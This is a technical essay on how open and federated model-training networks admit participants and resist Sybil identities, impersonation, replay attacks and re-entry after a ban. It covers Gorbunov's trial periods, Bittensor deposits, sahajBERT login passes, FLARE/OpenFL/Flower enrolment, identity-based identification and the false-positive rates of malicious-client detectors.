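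A hidden authority is risky because it may change its rules without knowing that anyone depends on them. Douceur points to a privacy proposal for IPv6, the newer version of internet addresses, that would have removed much of the central allocation CFS needed. This would have made CFS easier to attack even if its own code stayed the same. Mohaisen and Kim consider address tests useless against an attacker with a botnet, a collection of hijacked computers, because the botnet has addresses all over the world. They also consider puzzles that participants have to keep solving useless against a botnet, because the hijacked computers can solve them.

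The Agora run relied on a hidden authority of this kind. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, a newcomer first exchanged a Hugging Face token for a place in the run. The leaderboard counted all machines that used the same token as one contributor. The number of contributors one person could pose as therefore depended on how many Hugging Face accounts that person could open.

### A trial period for newcomers

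The peer-to-peer protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues normally starts with a fixed list of peers, which can only get shorter as the peers ban cheaters. For runs that people can join midway, they added a trial period. It uses the training work itself as the resource test:

1. A newcomer starts with an empty public record. It computes gradients like everyone else, but the others leave them out of the average. It may not combine other peers' gradients or check their work.
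2. At every step, it writes a signed hash of its gradient into the record.
3. The protocol picks random peers to recompute some of these gradients. They approve a correct one and get the newcomer banned for a false one.
4. After $T$ approvals the newcomer becomes trusted, and its gradients count. It must still record a hash at every step, and the peers ban it for a single missing or false one.

The number of newcomers on trial may not exceed half the number of trusted peers, and any other newcomers wait in a queue. With 16 trusted peers, at most eight newcomers can be on trial. Without the cap, a large number of newcomers would spread a fixed number of checks over more peers.

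Suppose that an attacker has one graphics card and two identities. At each step, it computes an honest gradient for the first identity with probability $p$ and for the second with probability $1-p$, and invents a hash for the other one. The expected number of identities that pass $T$ checks is

$$p^{T}+(1-p)^{T}$$

If $T=1$, the expected number is always 1. For any larger $T$, it is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1, so the attacker does best by putting all its work into one identity. With $T=10$ and an even split, it falls to about 0.002.

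How long the trial should last depends on how much damage the attacker can do afterwards. Gorbunov and colleagues want the model to recover from one attack and make some progress before banned peers can earn trust again. In their experiments with almost half of the peers malicious, a trial lasting 10% of the training time would have been more than three times as long as the slowest recovery. With about a fifth malicious, 1% would have been enough. These experiments measured recovery from attacks by a fixed list of peers and didn't test the trial period itself. Gorbunov and colleagues call the trial period a heuristic, and their proofs cover only the version without newcomers.

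The trial defends fairly well against the attacks in three of Douceur's four lemmas. In Lemma 2, an attacker reuses its resources for one identity after another, but here a trusted identity has to keep working. If the attacker moves its graphics card to a second identity, the first can submit only invented hashes, which the next honest check exposes. Lemma 3 concerns false vouching. A malicious checker can approve a false gradient, but the protocol draws checkers at random and requires several approvals for a newcomer. Lemma 4 applies when separate groups test at different times, whereas here everyone reads the same public record.

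Lemma 1 still applies. An attacker with ten graphics cards can pass ten trials at once by submitting only correct gradients. Gorbunov and colleagues accept this and aim to keep an attacker's influence proportional to its computing power. They assume that all attackers together have less than half of the total computing power.

They also name three weaknesses:

- An attacker can gamble on a temporary majority. The chance that one card gets $m$ identities through the trial together is $m^{-Tm}$, about one in a million for two identities and $T=10$, but the attacker can try again at every step. A longer trial makes this less likely.
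- Malicious peers don't need to do honest checks. They can approve each other without computing anything and use the saved time to support a few extra identities. The attackers' share of computing power therefore has to stay somewhat below one half.
- A banned attacker can return under a new key after another trial, and can do this forever.

The trial also needs public data, so it wouldn't work for hospitals with private records. If the participants are phones, the trial has to be easy enough for a cheap phone to pass, so someone with a rack of servers could pass it under a very large number of names.

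Agora also gives new machines no influence at first, but Pluralis explains that this is to bring them into line with the others so that they don't disturb the training. For 400 steps, typically several hours, a new machine only receives the averaged parameters. For another 100 steps it processes data, but its own parameters still have zero weight in the average. An attacker would have to wait through both phases, but the wait isn't designed to test whether a machine is honest.

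### Paying a deposit

A network can also charge for registration. Bittensor, where Templar trained Covenant-72B, charges a fee for every new key. Participants could once also register through proof of work, by solving computational puzzles. According to Bittensor's *Announcements and Developments* (2026), a rework in April 2026 removed that option and the limits on how many keys could register in a given period, leaving the fee as the only control on entry.

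A price of this kind can't punish anything a participant does after registering, because the participant paid it up front. Bittensor's *The V437 Upgrade* (July 2026) explains that a cheater has already collected its rewards by the time validators catch it, and a new key costs only one more registration.

The upgrade therefore lets the owner of a subnet turn part of the price into a deposit. According to Bittensor's *Registration collateral*, the network destroys one part of the payment and locks the rest. The participant gets the locked part back only by earning rewards, at a fixed rate per unit earned. If validators conclude that a participant cheats, they stop scoring it, so it earns nothing and the rest of its deposit stays locked without anyone having to confiscate it. The participant can start again with a new key, but must pay the full price again, including a new deposit.

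Let $R$ be the price, $s$ the locked share and $k$ the amount released per unit of reward. A cheater that earns $E$ before validators stop scoring it makes a profit of

$$E+\min(kE,\;sR)-R$$

and breaks even at

$$E^{*}=\max\left(\frac{R}{1+k},\;(1-s)R\right)$$

The table applies this to a price of 10 with 9 of it locked and $k=0.2$, the settings in one of Bittensor's examples. For comparison, it also shows prices of 10 and 1 with no deposit. It assumes that the subnet's token, in which the deposit is held, keeps its value.

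| Cheater's earnings before the ban | Profit if 10 is destroyed | Profit if 1 is destroyed | Profit if 1 is destroyed and 9 locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| 20 | 10 | 19 | 14 |
| 80 | 70 | 79 | 79 |

The deposit lets the network charge a high price and still return most of it to honest participants. An honest participant who stays and earns 45 gets the whole 9 back and pays only 1 in the end, while a cheater caught early loses most of the 10. But at the same total price, a cheater does at least as well with a deposit as with a payment that is destroyed entirely, because some of the deposit may come back.

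Deposits only stop cheaters whom validators catch early enough. In Bittensor's example, a trader earns 80 with a strategy that looks good until it collapses. By the network's own formula, the whole deposit of 9 would have been released once the trader had earned 45, so Bittensor is wrong to claim that most of it would still be locked at the collapse. The trader would make 79 with the deposit, compared with 70 without it.

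The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants to make money. Someone who wants to put a hidden flaw into a model may accept losing the deposit as an expense. Ten identities at a price of 10 would cost 100, or somewhat more because each registration raises the price.

### How open training networks admit participants

Deposits are off by default on Bittensor, and each subnet's owner decides whether to use them. Templar's history shows how much an owner's decisions matter. Covenant AI, the company that ran the subnet, left Bittensor on 10 April 2026 in a dispute over governance, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*. One of its complaints was that the network had suspended rewards to its subnets, according to Value the Markets' *Covenant AI's Departure Triggers Sharp Decline in Bittensor's TAO Token*. After the Covenant-72B run, Templar was itself burning 95% to 100% of the rewards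 meant for participants, TAO Daily reported in *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*. On a subnet that uses deposits, burning rewards would also trap honest participants' money, because they recover their deposits only by earning rewards.

Prime Intellect, a company that organises distributed training, asks for a deposit too, but relies on other checks. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Contributors' machines wrote answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a trusted cluster used the answers to update the model. The paper calls the contributors permissionless, but a new machine had to register on a shared ledger and wait for a signed invitation from a central server, the orchestrator. If validators rejected a machine's work, it lost its place and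 part of its deposit. The paper lists the orchestrator as a limitation because everyone has to trust it and it could fail.

The stake was 200 tokens, according to Prime Intellect's *Deploy Worker on Your Own GPUs*. But the company sent newcomers these tokens when they signed up, so an attacker who lost them lost no money. Newcomers also could not register until their accounts were on a whitelist. The whitelist and the invitation did more than the stake to keep people out, and both required someone to decide whom to admit. Under Prime Intellect's *Contribution Guidelines*, contributed computing power is a donation for testing purposes, and serious offenders risk a ban.

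Nous Research, another developer of open models, started its Psyche network in a similar way. Its *Democratizing AI* describes a plan to begin with a permissioned test network and move towards full decentralisation. Machines on the network recognise each other by public keys that they generate themselves, so someone has to control entry until the network can verify their work. Nous Research tried giving two machines the same data and comparing their results, but honest machines also differ slightly, and an attacker could hide small changes within the normal range. It called a practical method of verification "still an open problem". Its later post, *The Next Phase of Psyche*, says that programs on the Solana blockchain coordinate the training runs. These programs can enforce a list of admitted keys but cannot identify the keys' owners.

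### Limiting resources without counting people

Work tests and deposits both limit how many identities an attacker can use. In Covenant-72B, each participant used at least eight data-centre GPUs, and at most 20 uploads were selected per round. To supply half the uploads in a full round, an attacker would have needed ten identities doing convincing work, or about 80 GPUs. That is a serious obstacle for most people, but not for a large company or a government.

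The ceiling is less strict than it looks if every identity has equal weight. Suppose the minimum for joining is one graphics card, and ten honest participants have eight cards each but register only once. An attacker with eight cards owns only 9% of the hardware, but it can register each card separately and get eight of the 18 identities, or 44%, which breaks Krum's guarantee. Two more cards would let it defeat the median. Raising the minimum to eight cards would fix this but exclude everyone with fewer.

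A network can remove the advantage of splitting into many identities by tying influence to resources instead. On Lium, a marketplace for graphics cards that runs on Bittensor, validators can require a deposit of 25 tokens per machine. An operator with four machines then has to deposit 100 tokens in total, whether the machines belong to one key or to four. This suits a marketplace, where more machines provide more of the service, but in a federation of hospitals it would give the most influence to whoever had the most money or hardware.

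Nor does tying influence to resources make lasting influence expensive. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, studied what it costs to hold the influence of $s$ participants over many rounds. They proved that the cost can't grow in proportion to both $s$ and the number of rounds if the resource has four properties: its owner can divide it, move it between identities and use it again in later rounds, and the influence of the parts adds up to that of the whole. Money and computing hardware have all four. Fifty deposits still cost fifty times as much as one, but the attacker can keep using them for a thousand rounds without paying again. (Hardware also uses electricity, which does cost more in a longer run.)

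They also describe resources that an attacker would have to supply separately for each identity in every round. Each identity would need its own source of output that nobody can transfer or save for later, such as a device that produces proofs no other device can. But if the manufacturer has to guarantee that the proofs come from separate devices, the manufacturer becomes a hidden authority like the one Douceur found in EMBASSY.

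An attacker can benefit from extra identities even when it has to do all the work honestly. In the INTELLECT-2 run, a formula assigned each machine its problems based on its address, so that contributors couldn't pick the easy ones. Someone with ten registered addresses could work out all ten assignments in advance and answer only the easiest. The validators would find that every submitted answer came from the right model and belonged to the right address. They couldn't detect the selection without knowing that the ten addresses had one owner.

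## Tying every message to a registered participant

A list of admitted participants is only useful if recipients can tell which messages come from those on it. Otherwise an attacker can send messages in a registered participant's name without registering.

Impersonating another participant can give an attacker a second vote. Suppose ten hospitals have registered, one is malicious, and another is offline for the day. If the malicious hospital sends an update in the absent one's name as well as its own, it supplies two of the ten updates.

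Impersonation can also get honest participants expelled. In the peer-to-peer protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, participants ban any peer that falsely accuses another of cheating. If messages were unsigned, an attacker could send a false accusation in an honest peer's name and get that peer banned. In some of their experiments, which had nine honest and seven malicious peers, banning three honest peers this way would have given the malicious peers a seven-to-six majority.

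### Logging in to the sahajBERT run

Diskin and colleagues designed a login protocol for the 40 volunteers who trained the Bengali model sahajBERT, 30 of them Bengali speakers and ten outside collaborators. The volunteers used 91 devices, of which usually only 15 to 35 were active at once. Because devices came and went and exchanged data directly with each other, each one had to be able to check messages from unfamiliar devices without contacting a central server every time.

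The protocol solves this with a temporary pass:

1. The volunteer gives the organisers a Hugging Face username, and a moderator adds it to the allowlist, the list of accounts that may take part.
2. The volunteer starts the training program and enters their Hugging Face login details. The device has its own key pair.
3. The device asks the organisers' authentication server for a pass. The server asks Hugging Face to confirm that the volunteer owns the account, then looks for the username on the allowlist.
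4. If both checks succeed, the server signs a pass that contains the username, the device's public key and an expiry time. It also sends its own public key, which the device needs for checking other people's passes, and the address of a device that is already in the network.
5. When the pass expires, the device has to request a new one.

A pass is not enough to identify its owner, because a device shows it to every other device it contacts, and any of them could copy it. Each request therefore carries four more items. Suppose Alice's device sends a request to Bob's:

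| Part of the request | Bob's device rejects the request if | Attack this stops |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's pass | the server's signature on it is invalid, or it has expired | Someone who isn't on the allowlist makes up a pass |
| Alice's signature on the request | it doesn't match the public key in the pass | Someone uses a copy of Alice's pass, or alters her request on the way |
| The recipient's public key | it isn't Bob's | Someone forwards Bob a request that Alice sent to another device |
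| The current time | it differs from Bob's clock by more than $N$ seconds | Someone resends an old request |
| A random value that Alice uses only once | Bob's device has seen it in the last $2N$ seconds | Someone resends a recent request |

The signature covers all the other items. Without it, an attacker could simply change the time or the recipient.

### Replaying one message

In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message and sends it again. If the message reported finished work, the group might count that work twice. In a relay attack, someone forwards a message to a device it wasn't meant for.

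Suppose that $N$ is 30 seconds and Alice's device sends Bob's a request at 12:00:00. Eve is listening on the network and copies it. Since the request is genuine, the signature will always be valid, and the pass will be valid until it expires. Eve can try several things:

- **Send it to Bob again at 12:00:10.** The time is recent enough, but Bob's device has already seen the random value.
- **Wait until 12:05:00.** Bob's device may have forgotten the random value by then, but the request is five minutes old.
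- **Send it to Carol at 12:00:10.** Carol's device has never seen the random value, but the request contains Bob's key instead of hers.
- **Change the time, the random value or the recipient.** The signature no longer matches, and Eve can't make a new one without Alice's private key.

Bob's device has to remember random values for $2N$ seconds because clocks can disagree. If the request contains the time $t$, Bob's device accepts it as long as its own clock shows a time $t_B$ with

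$$t-N\le t_B\le t+N$$

which is a period of $2N$ seconds. Suppose Alice's clock is 20 seconds fast. The request that reaches Bob at 12:00:00 then says 12:00:20, so it stays recent enough until 12:00:50. If his device remembered random values for only 30 seconds, Eve could replay the request at 12:00:40. Sixty seconds is enough even in the worst case, when Alice's clock is 30 seconds fast.

Replies need protection too, so Bob adds his own pass and the random value from Alice's request to his reply, then signs the whole message. Suppose Alice's device asks how many training steps the group has completed, to check whether its copy of the model is up to date. If an attacker recorded Bob's answer and sent it in reply to the same question the next day, Alice's device would reject it because the new question has a new random value.

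### Proving that someone sent contradictory messages

All of these checks concern a single message between two devices, so they don't stop a registered participant from sending conflicting messages to different peers. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, for example, a malicious peer could announce one gradient hash to half of the peers and a different one to the rest. The two groups would then disagree about which gradient the malicious peer had committed to.

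Without signatures, Bob and Carol could compare the messages they received from Mallory, but a fourth peer, Dave, couldn't tell whether Mallory had sent two versions or Bob had invented one. If Mallory has to sign both versions, anyone can check that they came from Mallory.

Each peer passes every new announcement on to a few neighbours, so if a peer sends out two conflicting versions, both eventually reach every honest peer. Peers ignore any announcement with an invalid signature. They ban any peer that has signed two different hashes for the same training step and stage of the protocol. Peers do not need to vote on a ban, because all honest peers see the same evidence and apply the same rule.

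The signed message has to include the step and the stage. Otherwise an attacker could take an honest peer's hashes from steps 500 and 501 and present them as a contradiction.

A signature also doesn't stop Mallory from copying the contents of Alice's message and signing them as Mallory. This matters when the peers draw a random number to decide whose work to check. Each peer picks a secret number, announces its hash, and reveals the number once everyone has announced a hash. The peers then combine all the numbers using XOR, which makes two equal numbers cancel out.

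Each peer includes its own identifier in the data it hashes, so no other peer can use a copy of that hash. Without the identifier, Mallory could announce a copy of Alice's hash, wait for Alice to reveal her number and then reveal the same one. The two numbers would cancel out, so Alice would have no influence on the result. If every honest peer had a copycat like this, the result would always be zero, and the attackers would know in advance whose work the group would check.

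Some misconduct leaves no evidence that others can check. For example, Bob can't prove that Mallory never sent him the data he needs. In Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, he can demand Mallory's removal without proof, but only if he leaves too. Malicious peers gain nothing by abusing this rule. If seven of 16 peers are malicious and one of them removes an honest peer, six of 14 remain, so their share falls from 44% to 43%. But if Mallory could forge a demand from Alice to remove Bob, two honest peers would leave and the malicious share would rise to half.

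### How sites enrol in current software

Hospitals in a federation usually connect to a central server, and someone decides in advance which sites may join. Three open-source federated learning packages, NVIDIA FLARE, OpenFL and Flower, handle this differently.

In the central setup that NVIDIA describes for FLARE, a person called the Project Admin acts as the issuer. The Project Admin creates a root certificate, which everyone uses to check the other certificates, and a certificate and private key for each site. Each site receives its key in a package called a startup kit, which the Project Admin can send by email or file transfer. Anyone who copies the kit in transit can impersonate the site, and so can the Project Admin.

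FLARE also has a workflow that avoids sending private keys. According to NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning*, it works like this:

1. The site creates its own key pair and sends the Project Admin a certificate request, which contains the public key but not the private one.
2. The Project Admin approves the request and returns a signed certificate, together with the root certificate and the server's address.
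3. The Project Admin sends the site a fingerprint of the root certificate, which is a hash of it, through a separate trusted channel.
4. The site's software computes the fingerprint of the root certificate it received and compares the two.

The comparison protects the site against a fake issuer. An attacker who intercepted the Project Admin's reply could replace the root certificate with its own. The site would then trust the attacker's server and send its updates there. However, a site can skip the comparison by leaving out the fingerprint and still finish the setup.

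The fingerprint lets the site verify the Project Admin, but the Project Admin still needs to check that the request came from the right site. The manual procedure in OpenFL's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)* uses a phone call for this check. The applicant's computer displays a hash of the certificate request. The certificate signer calls the applicant, who reads the hash aloud, and the signer approves the request only if the hash matches that of the request that arrived. The call reveals whether someone swapped the request for one with a different key, but only if the signer already knows whom to call.

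OpenFL also has a faster method that doesn't require the call. The operator creates a token for the site, which the site exchanges for a certificate within 24 hours. The operator has to send the token securely because the certificate server uses it to identify the site. If the operators trust everyone involved, they can switch off encryption and certificates.

Flower identifies sites by their keys alone, and its *Authenticate SuperNodes* describes two modes. In the automatic mode, the server checks a signature with every request. This prevents impersonation, but the server accepts any key, so an attacker with a hundred keys can connect as a hundred sites. In the managed mode, the operator has to register a site's public key before the site can connect.

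| Software | Who creates the private key | Who approves the site | What happens before the site can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE, central setup | Project Admin | Project Admin | The Project Admin enters the site's details |
| FLARE, distributed setup | The site | Project Admin | The Project Admin reviews and signs a request |
| OpenFL, manual setup | The site | Certificate signer | The signer confirms the request's hash by phone |
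| Flower, automatic mode | The site | Nobody | No approval |
| Flower, managed mode | Whoever the organisation chooses | Server operator | The operator registers the public key |

The packages also differ from the sahajBERT protocol in how they protect messages after enrolment. When a FLARE site logs in, the server gives it a token and a signature that ties the token to the site's name. The site attaches its name, the token and the signature to every message. FLARE's signature is the same each time, whereas Alice's signature in the sahajBERT protocol covers the contents of her request. Someone who copied a FLARE site's token and signature could attach them to a different message, so NVIDIA tells sites never to share them and relies on secure connections to keep messages confidential.

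The token also can't settle a dispute over who sent an update. If a hospital denies sending a harmful update, the token doesn't prove that it did, because the server issued the token and could have attached it itself.

### Two accounts with one owner

The sahajBERT protocol ties each message to an account on the allowlist, but it doesn't ensure that each account belongs to a different person. If one volunteer had got two usernames onto the allowlist, the server would have issued passes to both, and their messages would have passed every check in the table.

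Only the moderators' choice of whom to list therefore limited each person to one place. They had some basis for choosing, because the organisers communicated with all the volunteers in one group chat and had consulted Bengali speakers there before the run about how the software should process Bengali text. Someone who wanted a second place would have had to pass as a second person in this group, or at least get the moderators to list another username. That is an obstacle among 40 people, but a moderator with 40,000 unfamiliar usernames would have little basis for spotting duplicates.

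The pass does make one kind of duplicate visible. If a volunteer runs three devices under one account, all three passes contain the same username, even if each device has its own key. An operator who wanted to limit each account's influence could group the devices by username. With only a list of public keys, the operator would need a separate record of who owns each key.

Certificates have the same limitation. When the Project Admin approves a request in FLARE's distributed setup, the software verifies that the request is intact and names the right project, according to NVIDIA's *Cert Command*. If one hospital applied as both "hospital-a" and "hospital-b" with two different keys, both requests could pass these checks, and the Project Admin would have to know that they came from the same hospital.

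### Stolen keys

A thief who has a participant's private key can sign anything the participant could. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Flower with encryption and key checks switched on. Raspberry Pi computers stood in for drones, because a crashed drone is an obvious place to find a key. Five of them trained a model together, and a sixth, the impostor, had a copy of one participant's private key.

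While the real participant was connected, the server turned the impostor away, because Flower allows only one active session per key. Sabo and colleagues then knocked the real participant off the Wi-Fi network with forged disconnection messages. This worked because they had not enabled the Wi-Fi feature that authenticates such messages. The impostor connected about 58 seconds later, or roughly one training round. It contributed updates in the next two rounds, and the server logged no authentication failure.

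The test was a single run of five rounds, and the model kept improving. It shows that an impostor can take over a place in the federation, but not how much damage it could then do. An attacker might not have to force a device offline, since it could wait for a battery to run out or a connection to fail. Sabo and colleagues suggest having the hardware prove that it is still the same device, but they leave designing and testing this check to future work.

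The sahajBERT checks don't forbid simultaneous use, so a thief with Alice's key and pass could send requests while she was still connected. In a system that bans peers for contradictory messages, the thief could also get her expelled by signing a hash that contradicts hers. The other peers could verify that her key signed both hashes, but they couldn't tell that she signed only one.

How long a thief can use a stolen key depends partly on when its certificate expires. Certificates from FLARE's central setup last 360 days, and those from OpenFL's token route last a year. In FLARE's distributed setup, the default is 1,095 days, so a key stolen in the first week could be used for almost three years if the operators relied on expiry alone. In Flower's managed mode, the operator can remove a stolen key from the server's list at any time, but someone has to notice the theft first.

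The sahajBERT passes were temporary, so a thief who had only the device's key and pass would be locked out when the pass expired. To get a new one, the thief would also need access to the volunteer's Hugging Face account. Very short-lived passes would limit the damage further but make the network more dependent on the authentication server. With one-hour passes, a few dozen active devices would need only a few dozen renewals per hour, which a server could easily handle. But if the server failed for more than an hour, every pass would expire and training would stop.

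The same delay applies when the moderators remove someone. The other devices check passes without consulting the allowlist, so a volunteer whose name the moderators delete can keep participating until their current pass expires.

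## Keeping expelled participants out

Removing a participant's key from the registry does not by itself stop the owner from registering again under a new name. If the owner can do so, even a detector that catches every attack achieves little. For example, if the detector needs three rounds to catch an attacker and the attacker needs one round to return, the attacker takes part in three of every four rounds for as long as training lasts.

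Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in online communities such as auction sites and support groups, where people know each other only by their records. They found that when names are free, honest newcomers are worse off because cheaters can start again under new ones.

### What newcomers pay when names are free

Friedman and Resnick model a community as a repeated game. In each period, every player meets a random partner. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. Everyone can look up what each name has done. After each period, a fraction $\alpha$ of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

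If players can't change their names, a mild rule is enough to keep them honest. Each player cheats anyone who broke the rule in the previous period and cooperates with everyone else. A player who cheats in violation of the rule gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period. The rule fails if players can change names for free, because a cheater can come back as a newcomer and the others will cooperate.

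The community can still deter cheats by treating all newcomers badly. Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway until they have a record of their own. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. Each time it happens, the newcomer gets 2 less than under mutual cooperation and the veteran gets 1 more, so the community loses 1. In a large community where mistakes are rare, the average payoff per period is about

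$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

compared with about 1 if names are fixed. If a tenth of the players leave each period, it is 0.95, and if a fifth leave, it is 0.89.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. Players could spare newcomers by threatening to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but then one accidental or malicious offence would end all cooperation.

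In the peer-to-peer protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, even honest newcomers must go through a trial period, because any newcomer might be a banned peer with a new key.

Charging newcomers a registration fee is another option, but it works badly if some people are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten periods on average, so a lifetime of cooperation is worth about 10. Wealthy players mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating gains 1, and there is a 90% chance that the cheater stays in the game and needs a new name. Only a fee above about 111 would therefore deter the wealthy, but the poor won't pay more than 10.

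### Names that cannot be replaced

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to give each person at most one name per community, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. People can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust them. An intermediary hands out the special names without learning who gets which one:

1. The applicant creates a new key pair. The public key will be the name.
2. The applicant disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, signs the request with the key of their real identity, and sends it to the intermediary.
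3. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't already received a name for this community, and signs the disguised key.
4. The applicant removes the random number, which leaves a valid signature on the real public key.

Friedman and Resnick compare blind signing to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. If the community later bans the name, its owner can't get another, even though the intermediary doesn't know whom the community has banned.

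The applicant should wait a while before using the name. Otherwise, the intermediary could guess that a new name belongs to the latest applicant. A cheater could also borrow a friend's real identity to get a second name, but Friedman and Resnick expect most people to refuse if the same identity matters elsewhere in their lives.

Lost keys are harder to deal with. If a participant loses its private key and asks for a new name, the intermediary can't tell whether the participant lost its key or was banned under its old name. It can't cancel the old name either, because it doesn't know which name belonged to that participant.

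Someone also has to decide how widely a ban applies. Friedman and Resnick ask whether a name on eBay should cover only auctions of Beanie Babies, all of eBay's auctions, or all auctions on the internet. A wider scope makes a bad record harder to escape, but lets others connect activities that a person would rather keep separate. A group of hospitals would face a similar choice between banning a member from one project and banning it from all.

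### Identity-based identification

*Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Szeląg, Chin and colleagues, 2025) uses lasting names against attackers that reconnect after expulsion. In identity-based identification, a participant's identity is a string of text, such as a name or number, and an issuer computes the matching secret key. A verifier needs only the string and one public key that is the same for everyone, so participants don't need certificates.

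The scheme builds on a variant of Schnorr signatures. A simpler scheme from the same family illustrates the principle. Let $G$ be a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Multiplying $G$ by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible.

1. Setup: the issuer picks a secret number $x$, the master key, and publishes $P=xG$.
2. Key extraction: for a participant with the identity string $ID$, the issuer picks a random number $t$ and computes $T=tG$, the hash $h=H(T,ID)$ and the secret key $s=t+hx$. It gives the participant $s$ and $T$.
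3. Proof: the participant picks a random number $r$ and sends $R=rG$, together with $ID$ and $T$. The verifier replies with a random challenge $c$, and the participant answers with $z=r+cs$.
4. Verification: the verifier computes $h$ and accepts the participant if

$$zG=R+c\,(T+hP)$$

The two sides match because $sG=T+hP$. The identity string goes into the hash, so a key for one string doesn't work for another. The random number $r$ hides the secret key in the answer, and the random challenge prevents replays.

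None of these steps keeps anyone out. To do that, the aggregator also has to remember the strings of expelled participants and refuse them.

### The experiment with reconnecting attackers

Szeląg and colleagues simulated a federation of 20 participants and one aggregator. The participants trained a small neural network to predict diabetes, using 70,692 responses to an American health survey divided equally among them. Training lasted 50 iterations, and either Krum or the trimmed mean served as both the aggregation rule and the detector.

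The attackers first sent crude random noise. The detector caught them and the aggregator disconnected them, but without identification the aggregator didn't recognise them when they immediately reconnected. They then switched to a stealthier attack called A Little Is Enough, which keeps false values within the normal spread of honest ones.

| Rule | Average accuracy without identification | Final accuracy without identification | Final accuracy with identification |
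|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.678 | 0.505 | 0.74 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.679 | 0.581 | 0.746 |

The model answered a yes-or-no question, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Without identification, accuracy recovered after each expulsion and fell again when the attackers returned. The final figures therefore depend partly on when the run stopped, and the benefit of identification appears smaller in the averages than in the final figures.

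The attackers were also easy to catch because they started with noise that the detectors could recognise and became stealthy only after the aggregator had identified them. An attacker that was stealthy from the start might never have been expelled, in which case a ban list would have made no difference. Szeląg and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on detection. Even with a good detector, an attacker who has registered ten identities in advance can attack once with each.

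### Where the identity string comes from

Szeląg and colleagues published logs of a participant connecting to the aggregator. The participant first announces its identity, a random-looking string of 32 hexadecimal digits, and the aggregator sends back the secret key for that string. The participant then proves that it has the key, which shows little more than that it received the key a moment ago.

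This exchange wouldn't stop an expelled participant from making up a new string and getting a key for it. Szeląg and colleagues assume that attackers can't easily change or replace their identities, which they consider plausible in cloud environments, depending on the security settings. They report no test in which an attacker returned with a new string. Their experiment therefore shows that a ban works if names are hard to replace, which identity-based identification doesn't ensure.

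The exchange in the logs doesn't protect existing names either. An attacker who knew an honest participant's name could announce it, receive that participant's key and get the participant banned.

To prevent both problems, the issuer has to check the requester's identity before it extracts a key, and it has to choose the string itself. For a hospital, it could use the licence number as the string and send the key to an address it already knows. An expelled hospital would then need a second licence to return. The issuer could equally well sign a certificate for a key that the hospital made itself, since the licence check enforces the ban in either case.

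### Whoever holds the master key can be anyone

The issuer computes each secret key from the master key and the identity string, so it can impersonate any participant. *A Pairing-Free Identity-Based Identification Scheme with Tight Security Using Modified-Schnorr Signatures* (Chia, Chin and Yip, 2021) therefore requires the issuer to keep the master key secure. Anyone who stole it could also create keys for participants that don't exist. The issuer would then have to choose a new master key and replace every participant's key.

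In the experiment of Szeląg and colleagues, the aggregator was also the issuer, so it could have logged in as any hospital, sent a harmful update and expelled the hospital for it. The hospital couldn't have used its key to prove its innocence, because the aggregator had created the key and could have kept a copy.

With certificates, participants can create their own private keys, as in the distributed setup of NVIDIA FLARE. A dishonest issuer could still certify a false key in a hospital's name, but the hospital could use the false certificate as evidence because it would contain a different public key. Several organisations could also share the issuer's power, so that none could create a credential alone. *WhiteCloak* (Lu, Cui and Lu, 2026) suggests this for its own system, which bans participants without revealing who they are.

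### Wrongful expulsion

A detector's mistakes matter much more when names are permanent, because an honest participant expelled by mistake can't register again as it could if new names were easy to get.

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, measured how often detectors make such mistakes. They ran several detectors on federations without any attackers, where every accusation is false. These are the shares of participants that the detectors flagged in an average round:

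| Detector | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 43% | 39% |
| FLDetector | 35% | 48% | 37% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 23% | 11% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 3% | 7% |
| SafeFL-CL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SafeFL-CL, the paper's own method, did best. It uses the history of the shared model to generate artificial data, then looks for participants whose models perform unusually on that data. On two other datasets, it flagged 1% and 2% of honest participants.

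Even a low rate is too high if a single flag leads to a permanent ban. DeepSight's 3% on MNIST would expel

$$1-0.97^{100}\approx 95\%$$

of honest participants within 100 rounds if its mistakes fell on them at random. In practice, the same participants may be flagged again and again, so fewer would have to leave. But these would tend to be the ones with unusual data, such as a children's hospital among general hospitals. *SMTFL* (2025) reports that its detector misclassified more honest participants when the data were highly imbalanced. Permanent bans could thus remove the very patients about whom the model has most to learn.

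Dou and colleagues therefore ignore a flagged update for one round and let the participant stay. They point out that attackers may behave well in some rounds, and that permanent removal could exclude honest participants. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes a compromise in which the defence keeps a short-term record of flagged participants and continues to act against them, but lets them regain trust if their behaviour remains stable.

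WhiteCloak bans a participant only after a set number of offences. Suppose a detector flags honest participants in 1% of rounds and attackers in 50%. If one flag is enough for a ban, 63% of honest participants are banned within 100 rounds. If a ban takes five flags, only 0.3% are, but attackers last ten rounds on average instead of two. If flags never expire, the higher threshold mostly delays the wrongful bans, since 97% of honest participants would collect at least five flags in 1,000 rounds.

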